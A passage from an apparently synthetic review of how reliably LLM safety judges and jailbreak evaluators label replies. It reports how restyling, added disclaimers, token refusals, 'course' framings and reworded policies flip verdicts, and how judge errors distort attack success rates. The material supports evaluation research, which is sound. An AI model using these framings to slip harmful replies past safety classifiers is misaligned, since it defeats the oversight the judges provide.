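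The raters called a tie in 94.6% of safety comparisons, so their figure was almost certain to be near 50%. The set also excludes refusals, and so omits many of the comparisons that matter most in safety testing. The judges' main error was picking a winner where people saw no difference in safety, and in those cases the judges chose the longer reply 68.5% of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found no such preference, but they lengthened replies without adding content, while the replies here differed in both length and content.

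Not all judges favor longer answers. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), one of four judges, Skywork, showed no length bias. According to the study, a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences.

Readers' tastes justify a judge's preferences when the score is meant to measure how much readers like an answer, but not when it is meant to measure whether the answer could cause harm. Someone who asks for bomb-making instructions would value a clear, thorough and polite reply. Clarity and thoroughness make the reply more dangerous, but politeness doesn't, so a judge that gives a higher score for politeness is wrong even if every reader likes polite replies.

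In some safety questions, though, tone is part of the content. When a user mentions suicide, a harsh refusal may deepen their shame, and Li and colleagues found that about 40% of refusals in this category condemned the request. There is good reason for a judge to prefer the kinder of two refusals in such cases, but an artifact test that treated kindness as a nuisance feature would wrongly count that preference as bias.

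## Do safety verdicts change when only the presentation changes?

Most attack success rates come from judges that read one reply at a time and label it safe or unsafe. Presentation is less likely to change these labels than the result of a pairwise comparison, where a slight bias toward apologies can decide between two equally safe replies. A harmful reply judged alone has to look much safer before its label changes.

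### One reply as a list, a news report and a story

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four open judges on 100 replies, half of which human raters had labelled harmful. A language model rewrote each reply as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story, and was told to keep the same information and keywords. Human raters then labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the originals for every list and story and for 99% of the news reports.

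In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of harmful replies the judge missed, and the second is the share of safe replies it flagged.

| Judge | Original | List | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% / 22% | 14% / 16% | 24% / 20% | 36% / 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% / 10% | 48% / 10% | 52% / 8% | 70% / 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% / 12% | 2% / 12% | 4% / 16% | 2% / 18% |
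| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 2% / 10% | 2% / 10% | 12% / 6% |

Each reply is worth two percentage points, so most of these differences amount to one to three replies. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 harmful originals and 18 harmful stories, an increase too large to attribute to chance. WildGuard's increase from 1 to 6 could be chance. Three of the judges were more lenient with stories in general, since they also flagged fewer of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3 was slightly stricter with stories.

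The rewriting model may have changed more than style. In the example that Eiras and colleagues print, it turns a plain list of methods into a florid story that names the same methods but would be more tedious to use. A yes-or-no label doesn't record a drop from very harmful to somewhat harmful, so when a reply was already borderline for the judge, a changed verdict might reflect a real drop in harm.

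Ordinary rewording can also change a label. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) describe a guard model that scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 for safety and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41. They gave six guard models paraphrases of chatbot replies and counted a reply as flipped if at least one paraphrase got a different label from the original. Fewer than 1% of the replies that a guard had confidently called safe flipped, compared with between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently called unsafe.

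The second range probably exaggerates the problem. The chance that at least one paraphrase flips the verdict grows with the number of paraphrases. If ten paraphrases each flipped it 7% of the time, about half of all replies would count as flipped. The small language model that wrote the paraphrases also checked whether they kept the meaning, so it may have accepted some that softened a harmful reply.

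Stronger restyling changed more verdicts on replies that the guard models had classified as safe with high confidence. When Pinneri and Louizos had replies rewritten as Shakespearean English, legal prose, melodrama or pirate talk, the share of these verdicts that flipped to unsafe rose from 0.25% to 6.5% for the larger Llama Guard 3 model and from 0.06% to 18.9% for the larger Granite Guardian model.

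Most judges also receive the user's request, and its format can affect the verdict. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven judges on Chinese replies. One judge passed a reply that repeated a harmful statement, apparently because the request looked like a harmless translation task. Another flagged nearly all the safe replies to several role-based templates. All seven caught fewer harmful replies when the request called for an acrostic, though an acrostic also hides the harmful words, making them harder for any reader to spot.

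### Verdicts that change without any cause in the reply

A judge may give two different verdicts on the same text. Researchers usually set its temperature to zero so that it always picks the most probable next token, but this doesn't fully prevent the problem. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), the judges happened to score 332 records twice. One judge changed its label on 9 of them (2.7%) because the software had padded the inputs differently when batching them and had doubled a marker at the start of the text. Two other judges changed no labels.

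A researcher can badly misread a style test without a measure of this noise. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues at RAND (2026) changed only the blank lines, spacing or indentation of replies to HarmBench requests. Four judges then gave the expected label for an average of 50% to 62% of the replies, depending on the type of change. The same judges gave the expected label for only 68% of exact duplicates of the original replies. Layout can therefore explain a drop of 6 to 18 points, rather than the 38 to 50 points a researcher would calculate by assuming the judges were always right on unchanged replies.

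Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than paraphrasing does. Their HarmBench results fit this, with 72% for paraphrases. On FORTRESS, a set of requests about national security and public safety, paraphrasing disturbed judges more, with 58% for paraphrases and 73% to 83% for layout changes. Each test used only about ten replies, so neither ranking is reliable.

### Nine additions to unchanged replies

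In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added a fixed piece of text before or after each reply without changing the reply itself, whether it gave harmful instructions or refused. A program confirmed that the original reply was intact in all 2,700 altered versions.

The 600 replies, half harmful and half refusals, came from public records of jailbreak attempts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. Six of the additions make a harmful reply sound safer, and three make a refusal sound dangerous. The researchers also sorted the additions by whether they only comment on the reply or make a new claim.

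One of the eight judges was a keyword check for stock refusal phrases. Two others used GPT-4o-mini with different rubrics (written grading instructions). DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus, Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b used the general rubric. Llama Guard 4 used its built-in format.

The researchers measured noise by having six of the judges score every original reply three times. The noise floor is the share of replies that did not get the same verdict all three times. The provider of Llama Guard 4 did not allow the repeat run, so the researchers inferred its noise from repeated scoring of some altered replies. The keyword check has no noise.

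The table gives flip rates in per cent for the seven language-model judges.

| Addition | GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To harmful replies, tone only* | | | | | | | |
| Disclaimer before the reply | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Ethical reflection before it | 4.8 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
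| Imitation of safety reasoning | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Moralising close | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *To harmful replies, new claim* | | | | | | | |
| Supposed course setting | 1.0 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Refusal, then a hypothetical frame | 19.9 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| *To refusals* | | | | | | | |
| Closing lecture on danger (tone only) | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
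| Opening that names dangerous topics (new claim) | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Opening that promises the information (new claim) | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| **Noise floor** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

Most of the entries are small. Zhou and colleagues tested whether changes in one direction outnumbered changes in the other, and corrected for the number of tests. Only three of the 63 entries showed a significant rise in errors: the effect of the token refusal on GPT-4o-mini with the general rubric (19.9%) and on Llama Guard 4 (8.3%), and the effect of the course setting on Llama Guard 4 (12.3%). The token refusal changed 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct verdicts. The keyword check labelled every refusal unsafe when it opened with a promise of the requested information.

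No addition moved gpt-oss-safeguard or DeepSeek beyond its noise floor. For DeepSeek this is weak evidence of robustness, because its noise could hide a real effect of a few points. The noise floor is also a strict standard. When three yes-or-no verdicts aren't unanimous, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the chance that two single verdicts disagree is only two thirds of the floor. For DeepSeek that chance is 3.2%, still close to its largest flip rate of 3.5%.

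Repeated scoring doesn't remove the large effects. Taking the majority of three GPT-4o-mini verdicts on the replies with the token refusal lowered the flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. The token refusal also made the judge less consistent, with split verdicts on 10.0% of these replies compared with 0.5% of the originals. Llama Guard 4's verdicts barely changed between runs, and with the course setting, 11.9% of the harmful replies flipped in all three.

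Some additions made judges stricter. With a disclaimer added, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged ten harmful replies it had missed, and with a moralising ending, Llama Guard 4 flagged 16. Neither judge cleared any harmful reply it had previously flagged. A warning that the material is dangerous can apparently serve as a clue that it is. These changes count as corrections only if the benchmark's labels are right, and a classifier produced those labels.

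The flip rate also varied with the reply's source and topic. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts changed for 39% of Vicuna's harmful replies and 26% of Llama-2's, but for only 8% of those from each GPT model. No verdicts changed for the 17 replies about malware or hacking, while 46% did for replies about disinformation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an extra sentence blends into prose better than into code. Llama Guard 4 had no flips on malware either, but it judged only 15 such replies, and at its average flip rate of 12.3% that would happen by chance about one time in seven.

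A judge's reliability can therefore depend on which model's replies it grades. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found such differences without adding anything to the replies. On replies to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, where guessing would give 50%. The two models' replies differ in content as well as style, so style may not be the cause. Accuracy was low partly because the researchers labelled only replies that another judge had already called harmful, which removed most of the refusals that are easy to classify.

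### Does an added claim count as style?

The additions that only comment on a reply are the cleanest evidence about tone. Together, they flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts with the general rubric and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. No other language-model judge exceeded 0.6%. The additions that make a claim flipped 6.2% and 5.3% of the same two judges' correct verdicts.

Even the 2% figure is uncertain. Of the tone-only additions, the ethical reflection had the largest effect on GPT-4o-mini. It changed 14 verdicts on harmful replies from "unsafe" to "safe" and 5 from "safe" to "unsafe", an imbalance that could be due to chance. But it changed significantly more verdicts than repeated scoring of the originals did. The reflection therefore clearly affected the judge's verdicts, but the evidence that it made them more lenient is only suggestive.

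Whether a claim is a nuisance feature depends on the policy. If the policy asks whether a reply contains usable harmful instructions, a refusal in front of them doesn't change the answer. Under the general rubric, a refusal followed by operational detail explicitly counts as unsafe, so the 19.9% is a failure under the judge's own instructions.

Whether the course setting should change the verdict is more debatable, because some organisations might permit certain material for authorised security training. But anyone can write that a text is for a course, and the judge can't check. A sensible policy would require evidence from outside the reply, so the claim alone should still not change the verdict.

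Both additions have several parts, which the researchers didn't test separately. The token refusal comes with a hypothetical frame, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o-mini responded to the apology, the refusal or the word "hypothetically".

Human checks support the view that the flips were errors. Two annotators examined 100 flips and confirmed 90 as errors. The other ten were supposed refusals that contained harmful material, so all 44 sampled flips on harmful replies were real errors by the judge. However, 51 of the 100 flips came from the keyword check, one annotator was an author of the study, and the other saw only 40 of the full set of 145 items.

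The replies come from old models, and most of the judges are small. Zhou and colleagues did not test any frontier model as a judge, so we can't tell from their results how common these weaknesses are among the strongest judges.

### The same model with a shorter rubric

GPT-4o-mini's two columns differ only in the rubric. The content-only rubric is much shorter and tells the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to look only for specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. It cut the effect of the token refusal from 19.9% to 1.7%.

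Before any addition, the judge labelled 291 of the 300 harmful replies correctly with the general rubric, and the published counts imply at least 286 with the shorter one. The lower flip rate therefore can't be explained by the judge having fewer correct verdicts to flip.

The improvement is hard to explain because the general rubric also includes an instruction to grade content and not tone. Zhou and colleagues think the shorter, content-only wording caused the improvement. But the rubrics also differ in how they define harm and in how much else the judge must consider, so finding the cause would require testing one change at a time. The shorter rubric was no better on refusals, where it had slightly more flips than the general one for two of the three additions.

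### A ranking that was unstable from the start

Zhou and colleagues also ranked the four target models by the share of their replies that each judge labeled unsafe. Even on the original replies, with nothing added, the judges disagreed about which model was safest. Vicuna ranked safest under the keyword check and GPT-4o-mini with the general rubric, GPT-4 under GPT-4o-mini with the content-only rubric, GPT-3.5 under DeepSeek, and Llama-2 under the other four. All eight judges agreed on only 55.5% of these replies.

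The researchers then randomly resampled the existing replies 2,000 times for each judge. For six of the seven language-model judges, the same model came out safest in only 39% to 85% of the samples. The additions reordered the ranking, but no more than expected from sampling alone, and the researchers don't claim that style caused the change.

We can't conclude much about safety rankings in general from this instability. The researchers had balanced the replies across the four models, so a perfect judge would have found almost no difference between them, and any ranking on this set mostly reflects the judges' errors. Testing whether style can reverse a ranking requires replies from models that differ in how often they comply.

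### Rewording the policy instead of the reply

A verdict also depends on the wording of the judge's policy. Zhou and colleagues' main test keeps the rubric the same and changes the reply. To isolate the effect of policy wording, researchers have to reword the policy while keeping the reply the same.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this with records of AI agents doing tasks such as handling a user's private data. Each judge read a record together with a safety policy and decided whether the agent had behaved safely. The researchers then reworded the policy in three ways: changing the sentence structure, using synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. For example, if a rule forbids sharing private information without verified authorisation, the third kind of rewording first states that sharing is acceptable with authorisation and then that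 it is a violation without it.

Three annotators checked that each rewording kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and threshold for risk. The researchers replaced any version that failed. They also ran each judge three times with the original policy and subtracted its disagreement with itself:

excess flips = P(verdict changes when the policy is reworded) − P(two identical runs disagree)

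Subtracting the disagreement between identical runs changes which judge looks least stable. Rewording changed about 7.9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and 4.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. But identical runs disagreed 6.8% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.7% for Claude. That leaves an excess of 3.6 percentage points for Claude and 1.1 for GPT-5.4-mini, whose true excess could be zero.

| Judge | Identical runs disagree | Excess flips, all three rewordings | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Verdicts changed by a more lenient policy |
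|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 2.7 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 6.4 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 9.1 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 6.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

The correction may subtract slightly too much. Weng and colleagues use the majority of the three original runs as a record's reference verdict, which is steadier than a single run. If a judge calls a record unsafe 90% of the time, two single verdicts will differ 18% of the time, but a single verdict will differ from the majority of three others only about 12% of the time. If the researchers counted flips against the majority, a rewording with no effect would give a negative excess. That might explain the −0.8 for GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the study.

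Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the five judges. In one record, an agent republished material from a public health website, and human labellers considered this safe. DeepSeek also rated it safe in all three original runs and after the sentence structure changed. When synonyms were used or the exceptions were moved, it rated the same behaviour unsafe and cited copyright, which it hadn't treated as a problem before.

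The last column is a control for judges that ignore the policy, since they would never react to rewording. The researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. This changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, and all but one of these changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges evidently do use the policy. Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. The largest cosmetic effect is 10.4 points, for Gemini 3 Flash after the change in sentence structure.

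The control suggests that judges may also overreact to words such as "any violation" and "clearly" in a policy. Human labellers had given some of the records the same verdict under a strict standard and a lenient one. On these clear records, the four smaller judges still changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts when the policy became more lenient. The comparison is loose because the labellers' standards weren't worded like the study's policies.

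Weng and colleagues also report that 18% to 43% of all flips by the four smaller judges were unreasonable, meaning they occurred on clear records after a cosmetic rewording. These shares don't correct for noise. GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips, yet 31% of its flips count as unreasonable, so many of these might have happened even without the rewording.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) also found that rewording a judge's instructions without changing their meaning can make the judge more or less strict. The versions differed in details such as whether they called the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator" or a "seasoned content safety specialist". The study did not measure how often identical runs disagree, so some of the difference in strictness may be noise.

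Claude Haiku 4.5 was a judge in both the study of additions and the study of policies. Additions to the reply flipped at most 1.8% of its correct verdicts, while moving the exceptions in a policy changed 6.4% of its verdicts beyond noise. The figures aren't directly comparable because one study used chatbot replies and the other used agent records, but a judge that is robust to changes in a reply's style may not be robust to changes in a policy's wording.

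Sensitivity to wording also varies by policy. Weng and colleagues repeated their test on 150 records with a second policy that was organised differently. GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest excess flips of the four smaller judges under the first policy but the most under the second, at 6.1 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.5 points.

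## How far can these errors move a reported safety result?

We can't tell how wrong a published figure will be just from the error rate on single pairs or replies. For figures based on matches, the error depends mainly on how rare true matches are. For figures based on a judge's verdicts, it depends on how often the model actually gives harmful replies and on whether the judge errs equally often on every model.

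### Rare duplicates, frequent false matches

Suppose a developer compares 10 million pairs, of which 1,000 are true duplicates, using a detector with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The detector finds 900 of the duplicates. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,000 pairs, or about 10,000. Only 900 of its 10,900 matches, about 8%, are right. If π is the share of pairs that are true duplicates, then

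share of matches that are right = recall × π / [recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)]

If half the pairs in a validation set were duplicates, 99.9% of the same detector's matches would be correct. For even half of its matches among the 10 million pairs to be correct, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%.

A similarity check can easily involve ten million pairs. A collection of 4,500 prompts contains about that many, and so does a comparison of 1,000 test questions with 10,000 training passages. If the check falsely matches one in every thousand unrelated pairs, each clean test question would have ten false matches on average, so counting a single match as a leak would flag nearly the whole test.

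That assumes the false matches are spread evenly, but shared surface features concentrate them. An overall false-match rate of 0.1% could mean 1% of the pairs share a template and the detector wrongly matches 10% of those and no others. All 10,000 false matches would then involve templated questions. A check of 1,000 random pairs would turn up about one false match, so the developer could easily miss the problem.

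Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect of base rates by using sudden moves in the price of US stock-index futures to detect economic announcements, then checking the detections against official calendars. On the central bank's meeting days, all 126 detections were real. On the first Fridays of the month, when the jobs report usually appears, 9.0% were false. On the business days when inflation figures might appear, 81.7% were false, because only about a tenth of those days had a release. Averaging the results from the first two calendars would suggest that 95.5% of the inflation detections were right, but only 18.3% were, close to the 17.7% the formula predicted.

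### From a judge's errors to an attack success rate

Chouldechova and colleagues give the corresponding formula for a judge that reads one reply to each request:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two models each give a harmful reply to 30% of requests, and a judge has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The judge would report a harmful-reply rate of 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70, or 32.0%, for the first model. If the second model's style lowers the judge's recall to 76% without changing its false-positive rate, the reported rate would be 26.3%, although the two models are equally safe.

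A fall from 95% to 76% corresponds to a flip rate of 20%. A token refusal in a hypothetical frame flipped about that share of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. Changes of tone alone flipped about 2%, which would move the first model only from 32.0% to 31.4%.

The formula also gives the largest real difference such a style could hide. The second model would need a true rate of 38% to have a measured rate of 32.0%. If its true rate were between 30% and 38%, it would be the more dangerous model but rank as the safer one.

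An error that is the same for every model can't do this. The formula rearranges to

observed rate = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × true rate

If the judge's recall and false-positive rate are the same for all models, the reported rate of harmful replies rises linearly with the true rate, provided the judge flags harmful replies more often than safe ones. The models are then ranked correctly even though their reported rates are wrong. With a poor judge (60% recall and a 20% false-positive rate), true rates of 10% and 30% are reported as 24% and 32%. The safer model's reported rate is more than double its true rate, and the gap between the models shrinks from 20 points to 8, which sampling noise on a small benchmark could hide.

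Shared errors push low rates up and high rates down. The two errors cancel when the true rate equals

false-positive rate / (false-positive rate + 1 − recall)

The break-even point is 50% for the judge with 95% recall. The example judge in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) has 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate, so its break-even point is 75%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. That judge had 87.1% recall and a 3.2% false-positive rate, which puts its break-even point at about 20%. AI reviewers matched each other at about that rate, and correcting for the judge's errors changed the figure by less than a percentage point. Where the judge matched only 5% of pairs, the formula implies a true rate of about 2%.

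When a model seldom gives harmful replies, a style that makes the judge flag harmless replies distorts the reported rate more than a style that makes it miss harmful ones. Suppose the judge catches 95% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A true rate of 3% is then reported as 7.7%, and most of the flagged replies are false positives. Lowering recall to 76% only reduces the reported rate to 7.1%, but doubling the false-positive rate to 10% raises it to 12.6%.

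### Wrong levels, right order, and a reversal

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models trained separately on the same data fail on the same jailbreaks. Its automated judge overstated how often the models failed, but the main finding held with human labels too. On a labelled sample of 1,148 replies from four models, people found that the model had failed to refuse in 30.1%, compared with 47.7% according to the judge. The judge missed only 10 failures but wrongly flagged 212 other replies. With either set of labels, models that shared a pretraining run had more similar patterns of failure than models that didn't. The gap in correlation was 0.156 with human labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The four models had the same design and safety training, so the judge probably made similar errors on all of them.

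In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), judging errors were large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind and another put it 11.5 points behind. Both judges were worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the answers were Gemma's. Recall minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 at chance, was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. The test concerned correct answers rather than safe ones, and the errors may have had nothing to do with style.

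The distinction applies to contamination too, because leaked questions reorder a leaderboard only if they help some models more than others. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on four general benchmarks, once in the original wording and once in paraphrase. A model that had memorised the originals should do worse on the paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In a simulation, the ranking changed little until half the models were given an advantage of about 16 points on half the items. Nearly all the measured advantages were 3.5 points or less.

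The evidence for stable ranks is better than the evidence for inflated scores. The median advantage was zero, which is equally consistent with no model having memorised the wording and with every model having memorised it to the same degree. Xiao and Cheng also trained some models on paraphrases and confirmed that the comparison fails to detect them. Paraphrasing can also make a clean model look contaminated. Clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases of one benchmark, HellaSwag, because the new wording was harder. Xiao and Cheng subtracted a clean model's gap to avoid counting this drop as contamination.

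### Which way the errors push

In the table, a safe reply that a judge calls harmful counts as a false match, and a harmful reply that it calls safe counts as a missed match.

| Reported result | Effect of false matches | Effect of missed matches | When the direction is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test items that leaked | Too high | Too low | Both errors occur at unmeasured rates |
| Score after deleting leaked items | Less precise | Usually too high | Wrongly deleted items are easier or harder than the rest |
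| Number of distinct items in a benchmark | Too low, so error margins are too wide | Too high, so error margins are too narrow | Both errors occur, or cosine similarity stands in for the correlation of outcomes |
| Performance of a jailbreak filter | More harmless prompts blocked | More attacks let through | The test prompts are easier or harder than those in real use |
| Attack success rate | Too high | Too low | The true rate could lie on either side of the break-even point |
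| Gap between two models' attack success rates | Too small, if the error is shared | Too small, if the error is shared | The error varies with the model |

The same false matches can make a leak look larger and its effect on accuracy look smaller. Suppose 100 of a test's 1,000 items leaked, and a model gets 90% of those right and 60% of the others. A detector finds 90 of the leaked items and wrongly flags 210 clean ones. The researcher then reports that 30% of the test leaked, although only 10% did. Accuracy is 69% on the flagged items and 60.4% on the rest, so leakage appears to raise accuracy by about 9 points instead of 30.

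Deleting all the flagged items leaves a score of 60.4%, close to the true 60%. The false matches have little effect on the score here because the wrongly flagged items are of average difficulty. If they shared an easy template, deleting them would put the score below its true value.

Huang and colleagues found that, five minutes after an announcement, false detections made one measure of the market's reaction in their price data 17% larger and another 35% smaller. They therefore warn against the common defence that errors in a dataset can only weaken an effect.

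### How much published rates vary with the judge

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' replies to the 400 requests in HarmBench, using 12 different prompts with the same definition of harm. Depending on the prompt, DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording within a single type of prompt accounted for up to 20.1 points of that difference. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points.

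Most of this variation came from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the benchmark and whose harmful-response rate moved by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, and requests about chemical and biological weapons moved by 4.3. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate ranged from about 6% to 18%, and copyright could account for about 10 of those 12 points. It is debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so a small change in strictness can change many of these verdicts at once.

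A stricter prompt affects models with many borderline replies most, so the resulting error differs between models. DeepSeek V3 ranked as least safe under every prompt, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places between at least two prompts in 84% of random resamples of the requests. Two particular prompts would disagree less often, because 12 prompts give many chances for a swap. The study has no human labels, so we don't know which prompt came closest to the truth.

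*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) does have human labels. It compares six published evaluators (HarmBench, JailbreakBench, JailbreakRadar, StrongREJECT, JADES and JailMeter) on two datasets. HarmBench has its own classifier, and the other five use the same language model as judge. One dataset has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them outright refusals, and people labelled 73 (22.1%) as successful jailbreaks. For three of the evaluators, we can work out the number of errors from the published percentages, then use the judge formula to calculate the jailbreak rate each would report if the true rate were different.

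| Evaluator | Safe replies flagged | Harmful replies missed | Reported rate (true rate 22.1%) | If the true rate were 5% | If the true rate were 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 10 | 6 | 23.3% | 8.3% | 56.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 15 | 8 | 24.2% | 10.0% | 55.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 30 | 18 | 25.8% | 14.9% | 49.9% |

JailbreakBench made three times as many errors as JADES, but their reported rates differ by only 2.5 points because false alarms and misses partly cancel out. If the true rate were 5%, the reported rates would differ by almost 7 points.

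JADES also did best on the other dataset, with 92.3% accuracy, followed by StrongREJECT with 89.5%. JADES splits a request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each, while JailbreakBench uses one overall verdict. The developers of JADES built the other dataset, which may favour their method, but they didn't build the one in the table.

Evaluators with less in common disagree far more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three models, using 50 AdvBench requests from a subset without near-duplicates. Keyword matching counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. The table shows average attack success rates.

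| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna | Translation attack, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% | 2.7% |

The levels differ several-fold between the three methods, which rank the three models in the same order but disagree on the order of the attacks. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong was the most successful of the eight attacks under the first two methods and the least successful under the third. Of 50 final replies from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase and repeats the request's harmful vocabulary, but it doesn't help anyone carry out the request.

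### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together justify comparing rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and they must estimate them accurately (measurement validity).

Unequal numbers of attempts break the first condition. An earlier study reported an 89% success rate for an attack that resamples a model's replies under many settings, compared with 31% for GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request. The resampling attack had 392 replies per request to choose from, compared with one for GCG. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 tries would produce at least one harmful reply 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with no jailbreak and at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them.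 The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request led one based on nested fiction by 32 points. When they limited both to five replies per request, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points, but this change also cut its separate searches from five to one.

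Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. With a 5% false-positive rate and 50 independent replies per request, a model that never gave a harmful reply would appear to fail on 92% of requests. Real errors aren't independent, so the true effect is smaller, but it can still change a ranking. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, had the highest reported success rate of any attack. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful. This adjustment can only lower a rate, because it doesn't add back harmful replies the judge missed.

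The second condition fails if the requests aren't harmful or if the judge errs more on some models than on others. One published set of harmful prompts includes a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities.

They give an example in which a judge is equally accurate on two systems but still makes their rates look different. Both systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge judges 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply a recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. They also cite a published case in which a rule-based judge put Claude Haiku at 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 40%, while a ChatGPT judge put them at 64% and 36%.

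### How much a clean result can show

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts these criticisms but argues that we can still calculate what a benchmark establishes. Suppose a model gives no harmful reply to any of AdvBench's 520 prompts. That result is about 14 times as likely if the model's true rate of harmful replies is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But the result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps us distinguish between rates that low.

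Kaur's calculation treats the prompts as roughly independent. If the prompts in each of AdvBench's 207 groups of near-duplicates always had the same outcome, there would be only 207 independent trials, and the factor of 14 would fall to 2.8. Overlooked duplicates can therefore make a clean result look much more reassuring than it is.

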